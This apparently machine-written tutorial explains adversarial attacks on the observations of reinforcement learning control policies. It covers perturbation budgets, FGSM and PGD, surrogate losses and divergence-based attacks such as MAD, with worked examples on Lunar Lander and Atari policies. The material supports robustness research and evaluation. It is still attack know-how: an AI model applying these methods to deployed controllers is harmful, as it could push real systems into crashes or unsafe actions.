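# Single-step and multi-step attacks on the observations of control policies, and the choice of step size

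## What is an adversarial observation perturbation, and how is its budget measured?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the action), and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a function (usually now a neural network) that takes an observation of the environment and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. An adversarial observation perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to the observation that reaches the policy. It leaves the environment itself unchanged but gives the policy wrong information about it, so the policy may pick an action that suits a different situation.

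Such perturbations first drew attention in image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied them to policies that play Atari games. Changing each pixel by at most a thousandth of its range often cut the policy's score by half or more. The paper used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which builds the perturbation in one step. The main alternative, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps. Both methods use the same setup, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and which quantity the attacker tries to increase.

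### A craft with eight sensor readings

In the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, for example, a small simulated control task in the Gymnasium library, a craft must land on a pad. At every time step the policy receives eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, angular velocity, and two yes/no values for whether each leg touches the ground. It then outputs one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The reward increases as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and levels out. Each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3 points, and the episode ends with 100 points for a safe landing or minus 100 for a crash.

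The return is the total of these rewards over an episode, and 200 points or more counts as a solution. Theoretical work usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, slightly below 1, while experiments mostly report the plain sum. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions of two value functions built on the return. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy π. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following π afterwards. For a craft falling fast just above the pad, Q is high for "fire main engine" and low for "do nothing".

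An attacker also needs the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's inputs, which measures how the loss changes as each input changes. Training uses the same kind of calculation for the weights, which the attacker holds fixed. For the lander, the input gradient is a list of eight numbers. If the entry for vertical velocity is −4 and the entry for angle is 0.5, then slightly lowering the velocity reading raises the loss eight times as fast as increasing the angle reading by the same small amount.

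### The policy acts on s + δ, the environment continues from s

The policy chooses its action from $s+\delta$, where $s$ is the true state and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The simulator then computes the next state and the reward from $s$ and that action. For example, if the craft is falling faster than its velocity reading shows, the policy fires the main engine a little late, while the simulator still computes the craft's motion from its true velocity. The perturbation can do harm only by changing the action, so one that leaves the action unchanged has no effect at that step, however large it is.

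Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this into a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states $\mathcal S$, actions $\mathcal A$, a reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and the discount γ. Zhang and colleagues add a set $B(s)$ for each state: the false states that the adversary may report when the truth is $s$. For a fixed policy, the value under the most damaging adversary satisfies

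$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big].$$

Inside the sums, the false state $\hat s$ appears only as the input to the policy, while the transition and the reward still depend on the true state $s$. The adversary picks the false state that makes the policy's action worst, counting both the immediate reward and all later rewards, and assuming that the adversary will keep choosing this way. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the worst-case value, so this value can be computed when the problem has few states. The model assumes that the adversary chooses based only on the current state and follows a rule that does not change over time.

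Zhang and colleagues built an environment with only three states in which the policy that is best without an adversary earns nothing under attack, because the adversary always reports a state that calls for the opposite action. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward, and the adversary can't reduce it because the policy ignores its observations. They also proved that when the adversary is optimal, there may be no single policy that is best in every state. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this result as central to this kind of attack.

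### Boxes and balls

Without a limit the problem is trivial, since the attacker could report anything. The usual choice for $B(s)$ is an L-infinity ball of radius ε around the true observation:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

In an L∞ ball, every coordinate can move by up to ε in either direction at the same time, so the ball is a box with sides of length 2ε. An L2 ball limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\epsilon$, so the coordinates share one budget and a large move in one leaves less for the others.

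The L2 ball of the same radius sits inside the box and touches it only at the centres of the faces. For the lander's eight readings, it fills about 1.6% of the box's volume. A corner of the box, where every reading has moved by the full ε, lies at Euclidean distance $\epsilon\sqrt8\approx2.83\,\epsilon$, so an L2 attacker who moves all eight readings equally can move each by only about 0.35ε.

The difference between an L2 limit and an L-infinity limit of the same ε is very large for images. The Atari policies of Huang and colleagues take in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 coordinates, so an L2 perturbation of length ε spread evenly over them moves each pixel by only ε/168, or about 0.006ε. Huang and colleagues allowed for this by giving their L2 attacker a radius of $\epsilon\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark of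 attacks and defences, applies an L-infinity limit to policies with discrete actions and an L2 limit to policies with continuous ones, and uses the same list of ε values for both. Unless the radius is rescaled somewhere in the code, an attacker on the continuous lander can change the observation much less than an attacker on the discrete one at the same nominal ε.

The box also fits some sensors badly. In *lunar_lander.py*, an earlier version of the simulator's source code, the leg readings are exactly 0 or 1. With ε = 0.05, an attacker can report a leg contact of 0.05, which no real flight produces, but cannot report 1 instead of 0, as a stuck switch would. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests that limiting the *number* of changed coordinates may be more suitable for yes/no features.

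### An ε without a scale means little

The same ε can permit a trivial error or a large one, depending on the units of the observation. The lander's readings don't use consistent units, and the Farama Foundation lists the factors that convert them. Applied to the raw readings, ε = 0.05 permits the following errors.

| Reading | Conversion factor | Largest error at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 10 | 0.5 length units |
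| Vertical position | 6.666 | 0.33 length units |
| Horizontal velocity | 5 | 0.25 units per second |
| Vertical velocity | 7.5 | 0.375 units per second |
| Angle | 1 | 0.05 radians (about 3°) |
| Angular velocity | 2.5 | 0.125 radians per second |
| Each leg contact | none | 0.05 on a yes/no value |

In the source code, the craft's body is about 1.1 units wide and the pad is 4 units wide. The attacker can therefore shift the craft's observed position sideways by nearly half the craft's width, but its observed tilt by only three degrees. This difference is an unintended result of how the simulator's author scaled the numbers.

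Researchers often normalise the observations first, typically by subtracting each reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so ε is measured in standard deviations. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, attacked Lunar Lander policies on normalised readings with ε from 0 to 0.2. Mohan and colleagues attacked the same task with ε up to 0.05, but the two ranges should not be compared directly because Mohan and colleagues do not state whether the readings were normalised. If horizontal position had a standard deviation of 0.2 in raw readings (an invented figure), a normalised ε of 0.05 would allow an error of 0.1 length units, a fifth of what the table gives.

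Dividing each reading by its declared limits is no safer, because the limits can change between versions. Version 3 of the task widened the limits on position from ±1.5 to ±2.5, so the same ε, defined relative to those limits, allows a position perturbation two thirds larger.

Even when sensor readings are normalised, a budget chosen for one task may not suit another. Zhang and colleagues used L-infinity budgets on normalised states of 0.05 for a simulated two-legged walker and 1.5 for a simple robot arm. Budgets for pixels are easier to compare because almost everyone scales pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the common budget of 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image.

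### The return and the surrogate loss

The attacker wants the policy to collect less reward. Written out, that is a problem over a whole episode:

$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad \|\nu(s_t)-s_t\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ at every } t,$$

where ν is the adversary's rule for choosing false observations. The steps depend on one another. A nudge that does nothing visible now may drift the craft to where a later nudge makes it crash. Nie and colleagues describe finding the optimal adversary as NP-hard, meaning roughly that no efficient general method is known.

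FGSM and PGD solve a different and much smaller problem, afresh at every time step:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L(s_t+\delta).$$

Here $L$ is a surrogate loss, a differentiable stand-in for the lost return. A common choice is $L=-\log\pi(a^*\mid s_t+\delta)$, where $a^*$ is the policy's preferred action at the clean observation. This loss grows as the policy becomes less likely to take $a^*$. Huang and colleagues introduced it for policies, assuming that the trained policy's own choice is right, and *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, describes the same construction.

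This loss doesn't account for the consequences of changing an action. Changing "fire main engine" to "do nothing" does little harm high above the pad but may ruin the landing just above the ground, yet the loss can be identical in both cases. A surrogate that uses Q seems better. It chooses δ to minimise $Q(s,\pi(s+\delta))$, the value in the *true* state of the action the policy takes when given the false observation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this, computing gradients from the value network back through the policy network to the observation. The strength of the attack depends on how accurate the estimate of Q is.

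An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack matters, even with the same policy and budget. They tested a two-legged walker trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, at ε = 0.05. Without attack, the policy averaged about 4,620 points over 50 episodes. Random noise reduced the average to 4,480. An attack guided by the value network from training did no better than noise, reducing it only to 4,589. An attack guided by a value function that Zhang and colleagues trained separately, with a penalty to keep it smooth, reduced it to 914. The attack using the original value network was weak because PPO learns the value of states (V), not of actions in those states (Q), so the attack searched for a false state with a low value rather than one that would make the policy take a bad action.

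Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst loss of value is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted perturbation can cause. A small enough change in the probabilities therefore guarantees a small loss, but a large change may also be harmless. With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, whereas two discounted returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is thus informative only when the probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point.

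Some attacks target the return directly. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two, SA-RL and PA-AD, which train the adversary by reinforcement learning. FGSM and PGD instead increase $L$, and whichever increases it more does not necessarily lower the return more.

### What the attacker knows

A threat model is the set of assumptions made about an attacker. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses similar headings. Here, the attacker's goal is to lower the policy's return, and its capability is to perturb the observation by at most ε at each step. In their basic form, FGSM and PGD assume a white-box attacker, who has the policy's architecture and all its weights and can therefore compute exact gradients.

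Few real attackers would have white-box access to the policy. Evaluators assume it anyway, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A policy that withstands every white-box attack within the budget also withstands every attacker who knows less, but the converse does not hold. Deliberate search also finds faults that random testing is likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Attackers with less knowledge can still do damage. When Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to another trained for the same game, the perturbations did less damage than white-box ones but still lowered the score significantly in most games.

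Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded attackers match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. That seems fair for images but is less obvious for a lander, because a real intruder might control only one of its eight sensors. A policy could fail against a norm-bounded attack on all eight sensors but withstand an attack on one.

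Even an attacker with full knowledge may not find the worst perturbation. Apart from noise due to averaging a limited number of episodes, the return measured under any particular attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, and a better search within the same budget may find a lower one.

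## How does a single gradient step build a perturbation, and on which losses does it fail?

The search inside the budget that needs the least computation takes one gradient step. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues found the first adversarial perturbations in 2014 with a slow constrained optimisation, and that Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it a year later with FGSM, which uses a single gradient calculation.

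### The best move on a straight-line loss

Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate loss $L$ with respect to the observation, computed at the clean observation $s$. For a small enough perturbation, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(s+\delta)\approx L(s)+g^\top\delta=L(s)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

The L-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. The term $g_i\delta_i$ can't exceed $\epsilon|g_i|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_i$ has the full size ε and the same sign as $g_i$. Hence

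$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \text{predicted gain}=\epsilon\sum_i|g_i| .$$

If there are two readings, with $g=(3,-1)$ and ε = 0.1, FGSM raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, for a predicted gain of 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. The second reading moves as far as the first, although its gradient component is only a third as large. Moving it less would not allow the first to move further, because ε limits each reading separately.

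Under an L2 budget, the coordinates share one budget, and the best step points along $g$. With the same ε, this step is about (0.095, −0.032), with a predicted gain of 0.32. Papers use the name FGSM loosely. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes two L2-normalised steps as variants of FGSM, so the formula is worth checking.

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, but FGSM leaves a coordinate unchanged where the entry is exactly zero. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) illustrates this for an agent playing Pong at ε = 0.01. In its pictures, black pixels mark a change of −0.01, white pixels mark a change of +0.01, and grey patches mark no change because the gradient there was zero.

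Because the gain is a sum over coordinates, tiny changes to an image can add up. If all 28,224 inputs of an Atari policy had gradient entries of the same size $m$, a step with ε = 0.001 would raise the loss by about 28$m$. With random signs, most of the terms would cancel, and the typical change would be about 0.17$m$, 168 times smaller. For the lander's eight readings, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.8, so random noise comes much closer to matching FGSM there.

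### What the straight line leaves out

The next term in the approximation describes curvature:

$$L(s+\delta)\approx L(s)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta .$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the observation. Each entry measures how quickly the slope in one coordinate changes as another coordinate moves.

With $g=(3,-1)$ as before, an $H$ with zeros on its diagonal and 40 in both off-diagonal entries adds $40\,\delta_1\delta_2$ to the loss. FGSM still gives (0.1, −0.1), where the linear terms add 0.4 and the new term subtracts 0.4, so the loss doesn't rise. At (0.1, 0.1), in the same box, the loss rises by 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6. The slope for the second reading is −1 at the clean observation but turns positive once the first reading has increased by more than 0.025. FGSM misses this change because it uses only the gradient at the clean observation.

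With a budget of 0.025 or less, FGSM would have picked the best point in the box. The step is exactly optimal if no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the box, because the loss then keeps rising all the way to FGSM's corner. A linear loss always meets this condition, and a curved one can too. FGSM can still land on the best corner by luck when the condition fails. Small budgets help because halving ε halves the linear term but quarters the curvature term.

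Huang and colleagues say FGSM succeeds on deep networks because these networks often learn piecewise linear functions "with surprisingly large pieces". Inside one piece, the network's output scores are exactly linear in the observation. How large ε can get before the box spans several pieces depends on the network and can't be determined from one gradient at the centre.

### The first attacks on policies

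In 2017, Huang and colleagues ran the first experiments using FGSM on trained policies. Their results are for the policies of that time. They chose FGSM because it took little compute, and accepted that a method using more compute might succeed more often.

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates Q for every action and takes the action with the highest estimate, while TRPO and A3C train a network that outputs action probabilities. For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept at most three, all scoring within 80% of the maximum, and averaged the undiscounted return over ten episodes.

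The budget that often halved the return, ε = 0.001, is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Converting the perturbed frame to 8 bits would restore the original frame, so an attacker must add the perturbation after the image has been converted to decimal numbers. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, but the DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially under the L-infinity attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

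Huang and colleagues also tried L2 and L1 budgets (an L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes). At the same nominal ε, the L1 attacker did the most damage by changing a few pixels a lot. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one. The comparison favours the L1 attacker because its radius was $\epsilon d$ for $d$ coordinates, so the L1 ball contains the entire L-infinity box, as does the rescaled L2 ball. For $g=(3,-1)$ and ε = 0.1, the linear approximation predicts gains of 0.4 under L-infinity, 0.45 under L2 and 0.6 under L1, so the approximation alone predicts this ranking. The L1 perturbations also transferred best. In most cases, those computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm worked nearly as well as those computed with full access to the target policy.

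Mohan and colleagues still include FGSM in their 2026 benchmark, but they say only that it increases the "policy loss". This omission makes the scores hard to interpret, because with some losses a single step from the clean observation does nothing.

### Losses that attackers use on policies

An attacker can increase an image classifier's error relative to the correct labels. A policy has no such labels, so attackers have used several other quantities, each written in the table as something to increase. A critic is a network that estimates Q or V.

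| What the attacker increases | Formula | Gradient at the clean observation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy against the policy's own preferred action $a^*$ | $-\log\pi(a^*\mid s+\delta)$ | Normally non-zero |
| Probability of a chosen bad action $a^-$ | $\log\pi(a^-\mid s+\delta)$ | Normally non-zero |
| Fall in the critic's Q-value for the resulting action | $-Q(s,\pi(s+\delta))$ | Non-zero unless the action already sits at a peak of Q |
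| Divergence between clean and perturbed action distributions | $D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)\big)$ | Zero |
| Squared error between sampled actions $a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)$ | $(\tilde a-a)^2$ | Random sign |

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for discrete actions. Huang and colleagues, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) and Nie and colleagues all use it. It needs an adjustment for DQN, whose policy gives all its probability to the action with the highest Q-value. A slight change to the observation almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the values and rescales them to sum to 1. They used the softmax only to compute the perturbation, and the policy still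 chose the action with the highest Q-value.

The fix can fail when the Q-values are far apart. If the best action's Q-value is 20 higher than the next, the softmax gives the best action a probability within about two billionths of 1. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, which removes the largest part of the gradient. Dividing the Q-values by a larger number (the temperature) before the softmax avoids the problem. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

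An attacker can also choose the behavior to push the policy toward. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* uses a target action that differs from the policy's best one, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that makes the agent follow an entire policy chosen by the attacker. Targeting lets the attacker take an action's consequences into account. For example, when the lander is just above the pad, the target could be "do nothing". But the attacker has to work out which action is bad in which state, and a small perturbation budget may not be enough to make the policy choose it.

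A critic can supply that judgement if its state input stays fixed at $s$ while the policy's input varies. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues let both inputs vary, and that holding the critic's state input fixed made the attack more successful. Some attacks deliberately lower the value of the false observation. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) minimise the critic's estimate for the perturbed video frame and expect this to lead indirectly to worse actions.

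Even the corrected loss can give a poor attack direction at the clean observation for some policies. DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, trains the policy to output the action with the highest Q. If training succeeded perfectly and the best action lay inside the permitted range, Q would be flat at that action and the gradient would be zero. In practice, training leaves a small slope, and FGSM takes a full-sized step however small the slope is. The direction of that step may then depend more on leftover training error than on what would actually harm the policy.

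An attacker may not always want to push Q down. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies policies that maximise reward while keeping a separate cost, such as a penalty for collisions, below a limit. Any policy that earns more reward than the best permitted one must break the limit. One of the paper's attackers therefore raises the expected Q-value for reward, to lead the policy into unsafe behaviour without a drop in reward that would reveal the attack. Another raises the expected Q-value for cost directly.

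### Why a divergence loss has no slope at the start

A divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Schott and colleagues use a divergence as the loss in their general form of the gradient attack on a policy. This loss is attractive because it requires no critic, target action or assumption that the policy's most probable action is right.

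A single FGSM step from the clean observation fails when the loss is the divergence between the policy's action distributions on the clean and perturbed observations. At δ = 0 the two distributions are the same, so the divergence is at its minimum and, if it is smooth, its gradient is zero. FGSM therefore computes ε · sign(0) = 0 and returns the clean observation for any ε.

Suppose the lander's softmax policy gives its four actions probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.1. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an action's score is that action's probability, with 1 subtracted for the preferred action, which gives 0.05, 0.05, −0.2 and 0.1. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the most common choice of loss, the derivative is the action's perturbed probability minus its clean one, so all four derivatives are zero at the clean observation.

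The zero gradient doesn't mean that the policy is insensitive. Consider a policy with one reading and one continuous action, which it draws from a Gaussian with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed standard deviation σ. The KL divergence is then

$$D=\frac{\big(\mu(s+\delta)-\mu(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the mean changes by 2 for each unit of the reading, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, then D is 0.08 at both ends of the permitted interval. D is smallest at the clean observation, where its gradient is zero. FGSM uses only the gradient at that point, so it predicts no increase in D.

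Zhang and colleagues pointed out the zero gradient and built their Maximal Action Difference (MAD) attack to get round it. MAD seeks the false observation that changes the policy's action distribution most, as measured by KL divergence. Each step adds Gaussian noise ξ to the gradient before taking the sign:

$$\hat s\leftarrow \hat s+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{\hat s} D+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\beta\eta}}\;\xi\right),$$

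followed by a clip that keeps $\hat s$ within the permitted range. Here η is the step size, and a larger β means less noise. On the first step the gradient is zero, so only the noise decides the signs and each reading moves up or down at random. That is enough to leave the bottom of the valley, and from the second step on there is a real slope to climb.

MAD can reach a best perturbation even though its first move is random. Suppose that the mean action is $3s_1-s_2$ and the first step raises both readings by 0.01. The mean action rises by 0.02, and the attacker can increase the gap further by raising $s_1$ and lowering $s_2$. If both readings had fallen instead, the gradient would have pointed to the opposite corner, which is equally far from the clean action. Every possible first move in this example leads to one of the two best corners, as long as the later noise is small compared with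 the gradient. With only one step, however, MAD would just add random noise of size η.

The tie-breaking is easy to leave out of a description. Wang and colleagues describe MAD, a rival to their own attack, as starting at δ = 0 with no noise. Followed exactly, that procedure never leaves the clean frame, however many steps it takes, yet they measured an average KL divergence of 0.753 under MAD on a simulated walker. Something missing from their description must have broken the tie, perhaps a noisy start, randomness inside the agent, or a rounding error that the sign function turned into a full step.

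An attack can also break the tie within a single step. One attack in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* moves the policy's output towards a random target action within 0.00005 of the original one. The squared distance to that target is tiny, but its gradient is not exactly zero, so dividing the gradient by its length gives a full-sized step. The step will usually go far past the target, which doesn't matter because the target serves only to pick a random direction among those to which the policy is sensitive.

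### Sampling actions randomises the sign

Another common loss for policies with continuous actions is the squared error between an action sampled at the clean observation and one sampled at the perturbed observation. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss as the standard approach and argues that one sampled action reveals too little about the whole policy. The one-dimensional Gaussian policy is an extreme example of this problem.

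Write the clean action as $a=\mu(s)+\sigma z$ and the perturbed action as $\tilde a=\mu(s+\delta)+\sigma\tilde z$, where $z$ and $\tilde z$ are independent standard Gaussian draws. The gradient of the squared error is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\delta}(\tilde a-a)^2=2\,\mu'(s+\delta)\,\big[\underbrace{\mu(s+\delta)-\mu(s)}_{m}+\sigma(\tilde z-z)\big].$$

The attacker wants the sign of the part that contains $m$, the shift in the mean action so far. At the clean observation, $m$ is zero and only the noise is left, so the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. The sign is right 53% of the time after a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, 76% after a shift of one, and 92% after a shift of two. Averaging over more samples helps slowly: at a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, the attacker needs about 770 pairs of actions to get the sign right 97.5% of the time.

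This noise makes a single FGSM step more effective than it would be with a divergence loss. With one action and several readings, the random sample flips either all the signs or none, with equal probability, so the step lands on one of two opposite corners. If the mean is roughly linear, these two corners change it most, one upwards and one downwards, but the attacker can't choose between them. Repeating the step with fresh samples makes this problem worse, because a later sample can undo an earlier step.

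Duan and colleagues avoid sampling by using the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures the overlap between the two complete action distributions:

$$D_B=-\ln\int\sqrt{\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,\pi(a\mid s)}\;da .$$

For Gaussian policies whose spread doesn't depend on the observation, which Zhang and colleagues assume for PPO, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence. The two losses then have the same gradient signs everywhere, so attacks that start from the same point and take sign steps of the same size produce identical perturbations. Duan and colleagues report lower rewards with the Bhattacharyya distance than with KL. This difference must come from a spread that varies with the observation, from different random starts or from chance. Like the KL divergence, the Bhattacharyya distance has a flat minimum at the clean observation. Duan and colleagues start their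 attack from a slightly noisy copy of the observation, with a standard deviation of 0.001 against a budget of 0.1. The gradient there is normally small but not zero, which is enough because a sign step ignores the gradient's size.

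## How do repeated projected steps work, and what can they find that one step cannot?

Projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient after every short step, so it can change direction where FGSM's single step would end at the wrong corner of the region of allowed perturbations.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced this procedure for images as the "basic iterative method" in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Each step changed every pixel by one brightness level out of 255. They ran slightly more steps than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the budget, for example 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constrained optimisation, and started it from random points in the budget.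 The attack raises the loss, but it is still called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

### The procedure, line by line

At each time step of the episode, the attacker has the clean observation $s$, the budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps K. The attack runs as follows.

1. Set $\delta^0=0$, or draw each coordinate of $\delta^0$ at random between −ε and ε.
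2. Compute the gradient at the current perturbed observation, $g^k=\nabla_\delta L(s+\delta^k)$.
3. Move every coordinate by α in the direction of its gradient's sign: $u=\delta^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^k)$.
4. Project back into the budget by clipping each coordinate: $\delta^{k+1}_i=\min(\epsilon,\max(-\epsilon,u_i))$.
5. Clip $s+\delta^{k+1}$ to the range of valid observations, if there is one.
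6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until K steps are complete. Then give the policy either the last perturbation or the one with the highest loss.

The environment does not advance during these K steps, and the policy's preferred action $a^*$ at the clean observation stays fixed, so the loss is the same function throughout. If the perturbation starts at zero, with K = 1 and α = ε, the procedure is exactly FGSM.

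Projection normally means finding the nearest permitted point, which can be hard. For an L-infinity box it is easy, because it only requires clipping the coordinates of $u$ that are out of range. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD needs this clipping because it uses a random start and an unrestricted step size. An attacker who starts at zero and takes K steps of size α = ε/K can't leave the box.

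The second clip matters most for images. If a pixel has brightness 250 and the attacker has a budget of 8, the budget allows 258, but the maximum brightness is 255, so the value stops there. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a library of attacks, requires inputs scaled from 0 to 1. The lander's velocity readings are often negative, so an attacker who uses such a library on a control policy like the lander's has to change the valid range first.

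Mądry and colleagues chose the sign steps in line 3 because they make the step size easier to set. Each coordinate moves a distance α, however steep the loss is.

### A worked example with two readings

Take a loss with two coordinates and a budget of ε = 0.2:

$$L(\delta)=2\delta_1+\delta_2-10\,\delta_1\delta_2,\qquad \nabla L=(2-10\,\delta_2,\ \ 1-10\,\delta_1).$$

At the clean observation the gradient is (2, 1), so FGSM moves to (0.2, 0.2). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.6 there, but the product term subtracts 0.4, so the actual loss is 0.2.

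PGD with a zero start, K = 7 and α = 0.0714 goes through the following points.

| Step | Gradient used | δ₁ | δ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.163 |
| 2 | (1.29, 0.29) | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| 3 | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.2 (clipped from 0.214) | 0.071 | 0.329 |
| 4 | (1.29, −1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 0.2 | −0.071 | 0.471 |
| 6 | (2.71, −1) | 0.2 | −0.143 | 0.543 |
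| 7 | (3.43, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 (clipped from −0.214) | 0.6 |

PGD's first two steps move toward the same corner as FGSM. But the slope in the second coordinate is $1-10\delta_1$, which becomes negative once δ₁ exceeds 0.1. From the third gradient on, PGD therefore decreases the second coordinate until it reaches the opposite edge. It ends at (0.2, −0.2) with three times FGSM's loss.

The highest loss anywhere in the box is 0.6. With either coordinate fixed, the loss is linear in the other, so its maximum must be at a corner. The four corners have losses of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and −1.

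### Why the steps end near corners

A coordinate whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by α at every step until it reaches the edge of the box, and clipping then keeps it there. This takes at most 2ε/α steps, even from the opposite edge. A coordinate ends up between the edges only if its gradient keeps changing sign, is exactly zero, or changes sign too late for the coordinate to reach the other edge in the remaining steps.

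*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) gives a more general reason. FGSM and every step of PGD use a linear approximation of the loss, and a linear function on a box always has a maximum at a corner. When Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on a classifier of small photographs, most of the pixel changes were at the upper or lower limit of the budget. They then searched only the corners, without gradients. On 100 images, the better of their two search methods generally reached a slightly higher loss than PGD, so ignoring the inside of the box did little harm in this test.

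For policies with few readings, an attacker can check PGD's result by computing the loss at every corner of the box. The lander's box has 2⁸ = 256 corners, so the check takes 256 forward passes, which a graphics card can run as one batch. If some corner has a much higher loss than PGD's result, PGD has missed a stronger attack. The check is impractical for an Atari policy, whose box has 2²⁸²²⁴ corners.

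### Cycles, and which point to keep

The best point can lie away from the corners. If the loss above is instead $2\delta_1+\delta_2-5\delta_2^2$, it peaks at (0.2, 0.1) with a value of 0.45. With the same α, PGD takes δ₁ to the edge in three steps, but δ₂ never settles at 0.1. It keeps alternating between 0.071, where the slope is positive and PGD steps up, and 0.143, where the slope is negative and PGD steps back down. The loss alternates between 0.446 and 0.441.

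If PGD starts at zero with α = ε/4, each coordinate can take only nine values, so the number of reachable points is finite and a long enough run must return to a point it has already visited. The next point depends only on the current one, so PGD then repeats the same sequence of points.

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) saved computation by stopping PGD once it began to repeat itself. They stored a short code (a hash) for each perturbation and stopped when a code recurred. The steps typically alternated between two points on the boundary of the box of allowed perturbations, perhaps because the gradient kept pointing to a maximum outside it. Some cycles were longer, but they found none in the interior.

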